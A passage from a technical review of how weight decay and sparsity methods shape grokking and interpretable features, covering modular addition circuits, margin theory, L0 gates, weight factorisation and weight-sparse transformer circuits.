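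On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples as networks trained with most other changes. In networks trained on modular addition, maps of the output weights sometimes showed the numbers arranged in a circle, and the circle was clearer with weight decay. However, weight decay is not necessary for grokking, since the best-known run used Adam without it.

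### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm inside one such network, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 1, which shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step. The network fitted its training data within about 1,400 passes and generalised after about 10,000.

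It adds numbers by rotating them around a circle. For a modulus $p$ and a frequency $k$, the number $a$ corresponds to the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/p$. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle, then combines two numbers with the identities

$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\sin w_kb,$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\sin w_kb.$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ up to a multiple of $p$.

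Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k=1$, so that each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosines of the two angles are −0.223 and −0.901, and the sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives $0.201-0.423=-0.223$ and the second gives $0.878+0.097=0.975$. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
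|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but adding a second raises its lead over the best wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60, because both waves are high only at the right answer. The gain from adding frequencies is much larger for modulus 113, where neighbouring numbers are about 3 degrees apart at $k=1$. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

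### Sparse in frequencies but not in neurons

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus sines and cosines at 56 frequencies. These waves form the Fourier basis, and the network's features are sparse in it because only five of the frequencies matter. Removing any of the five from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The matrix from neurons to outputs had a rank of about 10, with one direction for the sine and one for the cosine of each of the five frequencies.

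The layer was not sparse in the neuron basis. At least 433 of its 512 neurons took part in the computation, since a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in each one's activity. Frequency 14 alone accounted for 44 of them. Each of the 433 neurons was selective for its frequency, but someone who looked at the number pairs that activate it, without thinking of waves, could easily miss this.

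Nanda and colleagues also tracked when this structure appeared. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the network's predictions on the training data gradually came to depend on the five frequencies, while the weight norm fell and the test loss stayed high. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the norm fell faster, the network lost what remained of its memorised solution, and the test loss dropped. The Fourier sparsity of the weights rose sharply only in this last phase.

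When they trained the same kind of network without weight decay, it did not generalise within the run, and they found no sign that it had formed the rotation algorithm. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

Nanda and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the weights at strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and none led to grokking. They suggest that the penalty makes the network sparser in neurons and therefore less sparse in frequencies, since a wave needs a nonzero weight for almost every number. This is plausible, but all three strengths are large and the penalty went through Adam's rescaling, so a weaker or decoupled L1 penalty might behave differently.

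### More output for the same weight norm

Weight decay could favour the rotation algorithm because the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that produces answers, and an efficient circuit produces large scores from a small weight norm. Larger scores reduce the cross-entropy loss even after every training answer is correct, but weight decay penalises the norm they require. Training can therefore lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by moving norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

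Suppose a memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 4 to produce one unit of output and a general circuit needs 1. If output is proportional to the size of the weights, the total squared norm for one unit is smallest when the general circuit produces 80% of the output and the memorising circuit produces 20%. If output grows with the square of the weights, as when two layers multiply each other, the total is smallest when the general circuit produces all of it. A squared penalty on a single weight differs in the same way from a squared penalty on two weights that are multiplied together.

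Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, Varma and colleagues saw delayed generalisation only when the general circuit was both slower to develop and more efficient. The test loss fell immediately when both circuits developed at the same speed, and it never fell when the general circuit was less efficient.

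A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, whereas a general one does not change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorisation is more efficient. Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them on one-layer transformers, mostly on addition modulo 113:

- *Efficiency.* Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed a larger weight norm for the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks that used the rotation algorithm did not.
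- *Ungrokking.* Networks that had generalised from the full table continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.
- *No effect of decay strength.* The size at which this happened was the same for different strengths of decay, as the theory predicts, because both circuits pay the same penalty per unit of squared norm.
- *Semi-grokking.* Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least six of 200 runs ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%.

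Ungrokking is the most informative of these results. If weight decay only helped the network find the general rule sooner, a network that had already learned the rule would not be expected to lose it. The theory did not strictly imply semi-grokking, which appeared in only six of 200 runs. That is weak support, though many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising.

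Efficiency explains why a network gives up memorisation, but it does not explain why the replacement is sparse in frequencies.

### Why each neuron uses one frequency

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive this sparsity for a simpler network. They use the margin, which is the smallest gap on any example between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. Larger weights give larger gaps, so they compare margins at a fixed norm. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues shows that, for homogeneous networks trained with cross-entropy loss, the margin of the best solution under a norm penalty approaches the largest possible value as the penalty goes to zero.

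The network has one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For the numbers $a$ and $b$, a neuron adds

$$(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$$

to the score of answer $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are lists of weights with one entry per number. Let $\hat u_j$ be the component of $u$ at frequency $j$. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, the neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to

$$\sum_{j\ne0}\hat u_j\,\hat v_j\,\hat w_{-j}.$$

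Each term is a product of three components, so spreading a fixed weight norm over several frequencies makes the sum of the terms smaller. Suppose a neuron has a total squared norm of 1, shared equally among the three lists. If all of it is on one frequency, the product is $(1/\sqrt3)^3\approx0.19$. If it is split equally between two frequencies, the sum is $2\,(1/\sqrt6)^3\approx0.14$. The penalty also acts on a product of weights when it removes neurons or directions, but here it removes the weak frequencies within a neuron.

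Morwani and colleagues prove that in every maximum-margin network with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, trained on the full table, each active neuron uses exactly one frequency and the network as a whole uses every frequency. With all 56 frequencies for modulus 113 at equal strength, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. The right answer's lead per unit of strength is about 1.01, compared with 0.48 for Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies.

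Networks can solve the task without any Fourier sparsity. Morwani and colleagues construct one that uses two neurons to look up each pair of numbers. Each neuron has only three nonzero weights, but a list of weights with a single nonzero entry contains all frequencies equally. By their formulas, the wave network's margin for modulus 113 is 7.6 times the lookup network's at the same norm. The penalty therefore favours the network with fewer frequencies per neuron over the one with sparser weights.

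The same comparison gives a rough estimate of a critical dataset size. If the lookup network has to store only $D$ training pairs, it needs $2D$ neurons, and its margin at a fixed norm is proportional to $1/D$. It matches the wave network's margin on the full table at

$$D=\sqrt{2p}\,(p-1),$$

or about 1,700 pairs for modulus 113. This is close to the 1,500 to 2,050 pairs that Varma and colleagues used to look for semi-grokking, but the match may be a coincidence, since their transformers are different networks and may memorise more efficiently. The formula also grows more slowly than the table, which has $p^2$ entries, so 30% of the table should favour the general rule more strongly at larger moduli. Nanda and colleagues' results fit this. With 30% of the pairs, their networks generalised immediately for modulus 401, while for modulus 53 they failed at a decay of 1 and succeeded at 5. Under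 Varma and colleagues' theory, the stronger decay should affect only how long generalisation takes, so the failed runs may simply have been too short.

The theorem does not cover ordinary weight decay on this network. It uses a norm that sums the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths, so splitting a neuron into weaker copies does not change the penalty. An L2 penalty would favour fewer, stronger neurons. For ReLU networks, however, such splitting does not change the L2 penalty. Morwani and colleagues trained 500-neuron networks of both kinds on addition modulo 71. With squared activations and the cubic norm, nearly all of each neuron's input power was at one frequency. With ReLUs and an L2 penalty, the share was typically around 90%. Across its neurons, each network used all the frequencies about equally.

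Nanda and colleagues' transformer fits the theorem at the level of individual neurons but not of the whole network, since it used five frequencies instead of 56. One possible reason is that the transformer multiplies several weight matrices together, and weight decay on such products favours fewer directions. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others, and that the starting weights determine which set a network finds.

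### A task that leaves few neurons

On other tasks, grokking does produce neuron sparsity. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks of 1,000 ReLU neurons on sparse parity. The input is 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the network must output the product of three of them without being told which three. They used 1,000 training examples and a weight decay of 0.01.

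They identified the neurons needed for the predictions by deleting those with the smallest input weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Many neurons were needed before grokking, but afterwards the five runs needed 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. The surviving neurons had been largely inactive during memorisation and grew rapidly around the transition, while most of the others decayed towards zero.

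Eight neurons can recognise each combination of three signs separately, and Merrill and colleagues also give a construction with six. Four would be enough, but none of the runs reached that solution, so weight decay did not lead to the smallest possible network.

Morwani and colleagues also analyse parity, using a network whose activation function raises its input to the power k, where k is the number of relevant inputs. In a maximum-margin solution, every active neuron has nonzero weights only for those k inputs, all of the same size. The same preference for a large margin produces sparse input weights for parity, which depends on a few inputs, and wave-shaped weights for modular addition, which depends periodically on all the numbers.

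### Grokking without weight decay

A network can grok without its weight norm falling. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, using squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose.

They attribute the delay to lazy training. If a network's outputs can change a lot while its weights hardly move, then

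$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_wf(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where $w_0$ are the starting weights. The network then behaves like a linear model built on its random initial features. It can fit the training data this way but generalises badly if those features do not suit the task. Generalisation comes later, when the features themselves change.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. A large constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay. A small one removed the delay, even in Nanda and colleagues' transformer trained with AdamW and cross-entropy loss. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which may be why earlier studies linked grokking to the weight norm. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay could help by pushing the network out of the lazy regime.

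This leaves open why deeper networks trained with cross-entropy often fail to grok without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace the failure to rounding errors. Once every training answer is correct, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores without changing its predictions. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about $10^{-7}$ to 1 has no effect. When every wrong answer scores about 16 less than the right one, the exponentials of those differences are below that limit. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient from the right answer. On small datasets, this happened before test accuracy improved at all.

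Two changes let networks generalise without weight decay. The first replaces the exponential in the loss with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. With this loss, a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 40% of the pairs, while its weight norm increased substantially. The second removes the part of each gradient that points along the weights, so training cannot simply enlarge them. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

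Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay works mainly by counteracting this growth and so preventing the rounding errors. They add that its effect on the effective learning rate could also contribute. The result is compatible with margin maximisation. Gradient descent on homogeneous networks tends towards larger margins even without a penalty, and the rounding errors can halt this before the features have formed.

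Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They propose that gradient descent has a similar but weaker bias toward efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it. The direct tests of their theory all used weight decay, so the results support efficiency as an explanation of weight decay's effect but are weaker evidence about training without it.

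Networks that generalise without weight decay can also have less sparse features. Nanda and colleagues replaced decay with dropout and found that some networks still grokked. They measured Fourier sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate. The number embeddings of the dropout networks had coefficients of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for one-layer networks trained with decay on the same modulus. The dropout networks may have needed more training, but the gap suggests that decay makes the features sparser than the task requires.

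### The role of decay in recent theory

Theories from 2025 and 2026 give weight decay several roles. In Yuandong Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), it provides the gradient that trains the hidden layer. The output layer learns first, using random hidden features. If it fits the training data perfectly, no error remains to train the hidden layer. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, as in ridge regression, so some error remains. In experiments averaged over 15 seeds, networks with 2,048 hidden neurons, trained on 40% of the sums modulo 71, grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero. The gradient reaching the hidden layer was also larger with decay.

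*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training in two stages. The network first converges quickly to the lazy solution, and weight decay then moves it slowly, among solutions that fit the data equally well, towards one with a smaller norm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar late stage for two-layer networks, in which decay prunes the frequencies that are not part of the solution. This matches the late rise in Fourier sparsity that Nanda and colleagues measured.

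Decay could play both roles, starting feature learning early and pruning the result later. But the two roles have different implications for interpretability. If decay only starts the process, any method that gets the hidden layer learning should give similar features. If it also prunes, removing it after generalisation could leave features less clean. Researchers could test this by switching decay off at different points and measuring Fourier sparsity as well as accuracy.

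The strength of decay also matters. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) finds that decay acts as a threshold for whether the Fourier structure forms. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that Manir and Rupa (2026) found that networks with too little decay kept their memorised solution, while too much decay prevented them from forming a useful representation. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as still unclear.

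### Data without an exact rule

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking on algorithmic data and induced it on images, language and molecules. But delayed generalisation on natural data does not mean that the network has learned a compact algorithm like the one for modular addition.

Modular addition has an exact rule that covers every entry in the table, and a network can implement it with a small weight norm. Memorising the entries is much less efficient once the dataset is large enough. Varma and colleagues point out that realistic tasks need many circuits at once, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. There may be no clear gap between an efficient general solution and an inefficient memorised one, and so no sharp switch between them. Some of what a language model has to learn, such as people's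 dates of birth, follows no rule, so weight decay can only penalise the weights that store these facts, without replacing them with something more general.

The amount of data also matters. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers. It grokked when they limited it to 700 examples, but when they used new examples at every step, its training and test losses fell together. Language models usually train on each text about once, as in the second case, so weight decay has less memorisation to remove.

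Varma and colleagues cite a result by Singh and colleagues that is closer to language models. Without weight decay, transformers first learned to use information from their current input (in-context learning) but later went back to relying on facts stored in their weights. With weight decay, in-context learning remained strong. Varma and colleagues suspect that it is the more efficient circuit, but they did not test this.

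## Penalties and constraints that set individual weights to zero

Weight decay can switch off neurons and remove directions, but it leaves most weights of a working neuron nonzero, so a researcher may have to follow thousands of connections to find out how the neuron gets its value. Other methods remove individual connections, either by penalising nonzero weights or by setting the smallest weights to zero during training. Researchers at OpenAI used the second approach to train language models in which the computation behind some simple predictions is small enough to read, but these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones.

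### L1 penalties, groups and connection lengths

Gradient descent on a loss with an L1 penalty seldom produces exact zeros, because its fixed-size steps jump over zero. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2023) tested plain gradient descent and Adam at four learning rates on a lasso problem with a known exact solution, and neither reached a sparse solution. The shrinkage operator can set weights exactly to zero, but even a correctly solved L1 penalty shrinks the weights it keeps, as in the earlier example with five weights.

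Group lasso penalises the length of each group of weights, so it can remove a whole group but does not make the surviving groups sparse. For example, the groups $(5,0)$ and $(3,4)$ incur the same penalty because both have length 5. Group lasso therefore produces neuron sparsity but leaves dense connections between the remaining neurons.

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, makes the L1 penalty depend on the length of a connection. The method places neurons at points in space and adds a cost proportional to

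$$\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$. A connection three times as long has to reduce the loss three times as much to survive. An ordinary L1 penalty does not depend on the order of neurons in a layer, so the neurons for one subtask can end up anywhere. With the length cost, it is cheaper to place them side by side. Gradient descent changes weights but not positions, so the method also swaps neurons when this shortens the connections.

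In small networks trained on formulas, classification and algorithmic tasks, the surviving connections formed visible modules. Some of this visible structure comes only from rearranging neurons, since swapping two neurons along with their weights does not change what the network computes. The penalty can also change the computation by removing long connections between modules.

### Gates that count the weights

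An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ for every nonzero weight, whatever its size. With the loss $(w-a)^2$, the best weight is $a$ if $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. For $\lambda=0.25$, the five weights become 0, −0.7, 0.8, 0 and 1.0. The zeros are the same as under the L1 penalty, but the other weights keep their full size.

Gradient descent cannot minimise this penalty directly, because the count is constant except for a jump at zero. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, replace each weight with a product $\tilde w_jz_j$, where $z_j$ is a random gate between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average loss plus

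$$\lambda\sum_j P(z_j\neq0).$$

To set a gate, the method draws a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution with a trainable location $\alpha_j$. It stretches the number to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The gate can therefore be exactly zero, and the probability that it is zero changes smoothly with $\alpha_j$. With $\alpha_j$ at its midpoint of 1 and a typical spread, the gate is nonzero 77% of the time. After training, a fixed value replaces the random draw.

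Several weights can share a gate. Louizos and colleagues used one gate per neuron or filter in their experiments, so their results are about neuron sparsity.

Later researchers found it hard to control how many gates stayed active. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on small photographs with penalty strengths spanning several orders of magnitude. Over most of this range, more than 80% of the gates stayed active, and then the share dropped suddenly to below 40%. Even for a simple network, finding the strength that left half the gates active took at least six full training runs. Their method instead sets a target share of active gates and increases the penalty while too many are active. Once the network meets the target, the penalty drops to zero.

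They also cite hundreds of experiments by Gale and colleagues with a larger network, ResNet-50. The network either kept its accuracy without becoming sparse or became sparse and did little better than guessing. One cause seems to be too low a learning rate for the gates. In a similar network, the gates hardly changed at a learning rate of 0.1 but separated into open and closed ones at a rate of 6.

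### Weight decay that closes gates

Adding weight decay to a gated network can remove more weights than intended. Louizos and colleagues write the combined L2 penalty as

$$\sum_j P(z_j\neq0)\,\tilde w_j^2.$$

Training can lower this sum by shrinking the weight or closing the gate. The pressure to close a gate is proportional to the sum of the squared weights it controls, so weight decay acts as a second L0 penalty. This penalty is strongest for the groups with the largest weights, which may well be the ones that contribute most to the network's performance.

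Gallego-Posada and colleagues measured the effect in a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, aiming to close 30% of the gates in each layer. In the first convolutional layer, about 60% of the gates closed. When they blocked the gradient from the L2 penalty to the gates, so that decay could only shrink the weights, about 30% closed.

### Writing each weight as a product

An L2 penalty can also do the work of an L1 penalty. A ReLU neuron's strength is a product of incoming and outgoing weights, which is why weight decay can remove the neuron. Ziyin and Wang's method, spred, creates such a product for every weight. It writes $w=uv$ and adds $\kappa(u^2+v^2)$ to the loss. For a given $w$, this is smallest when $|u|=|v|=\sqrt{|w|}$, so

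$$\min_{uv=w}\kappa\,(u^2+v^2)=2\kappa\,|w|.$$

After training, one multiplies the factors together and gets a network of the original size.

Ziyin and Wang prove that, for any differentiable loss, the local minima of the factored problem correspond exactly to those of the L1 problem, so the extra parameters do not add bad solutions. On the lasso problem where direct gradient descent had failed, spred matched the exact solution at every penalty strength. It lengthened each ResNet-18 training step by less than 5%. Multiplying all the weights in a group by one extra number $u$ turns the L2 penalty into a group lasso. The factors approach zero gradually, as under ordinary decay, and Ziyin and Wang suggest deleting neural network weights below about 0.001 to save training time.

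Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, use $D$ factors instead of two. The sum of their squares is smallest when all have the same size, which gives

$$\min_{\omega_1\cdots\omega_D=w}\ \sum_{d=1}^D\omega_d^2=D\,|w|^{2/D}.$$

Using more factors increases the penalty on small weights relative to large ones, as in a product of several matrices. A weight of 0.01 adds a hundredth as much to the penalty as a weight of 1 when there are two factors, and a tenth as much when there are four.

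The choice of penalty can determine whether a sparse or a dense solution is favored, as in this example based on one in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that ten weights would ideally all be 1, but the loss allows a total squared deviation of 9. The network can keep one weight at 1 and set the rest to zero, or shrink all ten to about 0.05. An L1 penalty is lower for the dense solution, where the absolute weights add up to 0.51, than for the sparse one, where they add up to 1. With four factors, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the absolute weights, so it is lower for the sparse solution, where that sum is 1, than for the dense one, where it is 2.27.

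Training becomes harder as the number of factors per weight grows. For example, a neuron with 100 inputs might normally start with weights around 0.1 in size. If each weight is instead a product of four factors of that size, it starts at around 0.0001, and the signal fades from layer to layer. Starting with larger factors restores the typical weight size, but too many weights still start close to zero and never move. Kolb and colleagues therefore also exclude extreme starting values.

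The learning rate must also be high enough. In one of their four-factor networks, a higher rate set 99.4% of the weights to zero, while a low rate gave a dense solution that generalised equally well. With suitable settings, using more than two factors usually gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than using two.

### When the product needs explicit decay

In some linear models whose coefficients are products of weights, gradient descent finds sparse solutions without any penalty if the weights start close to zero. Xu and colleagues show that when the weights start larger, only explicit decay removes those that the loss does not affect. Their general theorem assumes that the best solution has all weights at zero and that updates from the loss stay within a fixed subspace with fewer dimensions than there are weights. The theorem shows why decay can be necessary, but real networks have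 to trade sparsity against accuracy, so it can't be used to predict how sparse they will become.

The optimiser can also change the penalty that results from decaying the factors. Xu and colleagues analyse products of $K$ factors with step sizes that they compare to AdamW's. The resulting penalty has a term in $|w|^{1+1/K}$, which does not produce zeros, and a sparse term in $|w|^{2/K}$, which is multiplied by a small constant $\epsilon$. Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar factor of $\epsilon$ for products of matrices under AdamW. Decoupled decay may therefore make factoring the weights considerably less effective at setting them to zero.

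Xu and colleagues' own method, ReWA, combines products, decay and adjustable step sizes. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with ReWA kept competitive accuracy until fewer than 1% of its weights remained. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the network's features were easier to interpret.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested the interpretability of transformers similar to GPT-2 that they trained on Python code. They limited the number of nonzero weights directly by keeping the largest entries of each weight matrix after every AdamW step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually lowered this limit over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

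The remaining weights do not shrink as they would under an L1 penalty, although AdamW's weight decay of 0.1 still applies. A zeroed weight still gets gradients, but it returns only if a single step makes it large enough to displace one of the remaining weights. Early choices about which weights to keep can therefore be hard to reverse, and Gao and colleagues suspect that their method is inefficient at searching the possible patterns of connections.

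On a small language-modelling task, learned gates had slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Under strong penalties they often switched off every weight, which ended learning, so the penalty had to be capped.

Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits, the parts of a model that perform a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers. Its edges are the nonzero weights that connect the nodes.

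To find a small circuit, they trained an on-off switch for every node to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen task loss, usually 0.15. At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same overall loss. Switching off only the circuit's nodes badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

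Part of this difference comes from how circuit size is measured. Gao and colleagues mainly count edges, and in a dense model almost every possible edge between nodes exists. A dense model's circuit can therefore be much larger than a sparse model's, even when both have the same number of nodes.

### What the circuits look like

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The main components are connected to the whole network by 41 edges, so someone could perhaps have found this circuit without knowing the task.

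A second circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The average falls in a long list, so if this explanation is right, the model should lose track of the nesting there. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit.

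Some nodes had the same meaning across the training data, but others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Measures of interpretability also gave conflicting results. Allowing fewer nonzero weights produced smaller circuits, but it generally made it harder to replace each node's activation with an on-off value without hurting task performance, though these results were noisy.

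Activations in the residual stream became sparser as the weights did. Gao and colleagues measured this by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest, so the result does not mean that more activations were exactly zero. They also enforced some activation sparsity by keeping only the largest quarter of the values at each node location. A moderate limit helped, but a strict one worsened the trade-off between ability and circuit size.

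### Width and computing cost

In a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights mean smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. With twice as many neurons and the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has half as many connections on average, and there are more possible ways to arrange them.

Weight decay tends to remove whole units, but it does not make the connections between the remaining units sparse. In Mehta and colleagues' image classifier, it removed up to 70% of the filters. In weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, the connections are sparse and dead neurons are an unwanted side effect. Gao and colleagues keep at least four nonzero weights per neuron to prevent them.

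The two approaches also differ under rotation, which leaves an L2 penalty unchanged. In the earlier example with colour and shape, the rotated pair of neurons has four nonzero input weights instead of two, so a limit on nonzero weights favours the unrotated pair. This aligns neurons with the inputs, which helps only if the inputs are meaningful. When Whittington and colleagues mixed the factors at random, sparse weights did not separate them. A language model's inputs are separate tokens, so a neuron with few connections may combine only a few recognisable symbols. This could help explain why weight sparsity worked better in language models.

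Models with few nonzero weights take a lot of computing, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Scattered nonzero weights do not fit the dense blocks. Gao and colleagues expect these models never to be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists both problems.

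### Circuits that differ from the full model

The strongest criticism concerns how Gao and colleagues extract circuits. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeats the experiment on simple English stories and counts nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

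The same procedure also found circuits for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, where a pronoun belonged. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Switching off thousands of nodes can apparently create behaviour that the full model does not have.

Some nodes changed meaning when the rest of the model was switched off. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. Circuits could also generalise differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The researcher extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many circuits did this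 and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct answer 81% probability in those cases.

These experiments switch nodes off by setting them to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to their average value, which usually gives larger circuits and may be more faithful. The criticism applies to the extraction method, and sparse training itself may still make models easier to understand. But the criticism weakens the 16-fold comparison, because a small circuit may not be the one the model uses.

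### Testing single weights and neurons

Researchers can also test individual weights without extracting a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) sets one nonzero weight at a time to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speaking". The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The table gives the share of weights whose rules passed reliably on new text.

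| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison. The share of weights with a reliable short rule is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. Some of this gap arises because single weights in dense models rarely have much effect, which leaves little to explain. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short rule.

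A limit on activations can make neurons easier to interpret without any limit on weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. A language model described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active on other texts. The average score was 0.87 for the sparse model, 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.67 for a dense model of the same width, where guessing would score 0.5. These results do not show whether sparse activations or sparse weights are better, because this test concerns what activates a neuron, whereas Gao and colleagues mainly measured how neurons connect.

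### Sparse accounts of dense models

Because weight-sparse models need so much compute, researchers would like to use them to understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and an existing dense model. The training loss rewards accurate translation and combinations of layers from both models that give the dense model's predictions.

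In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

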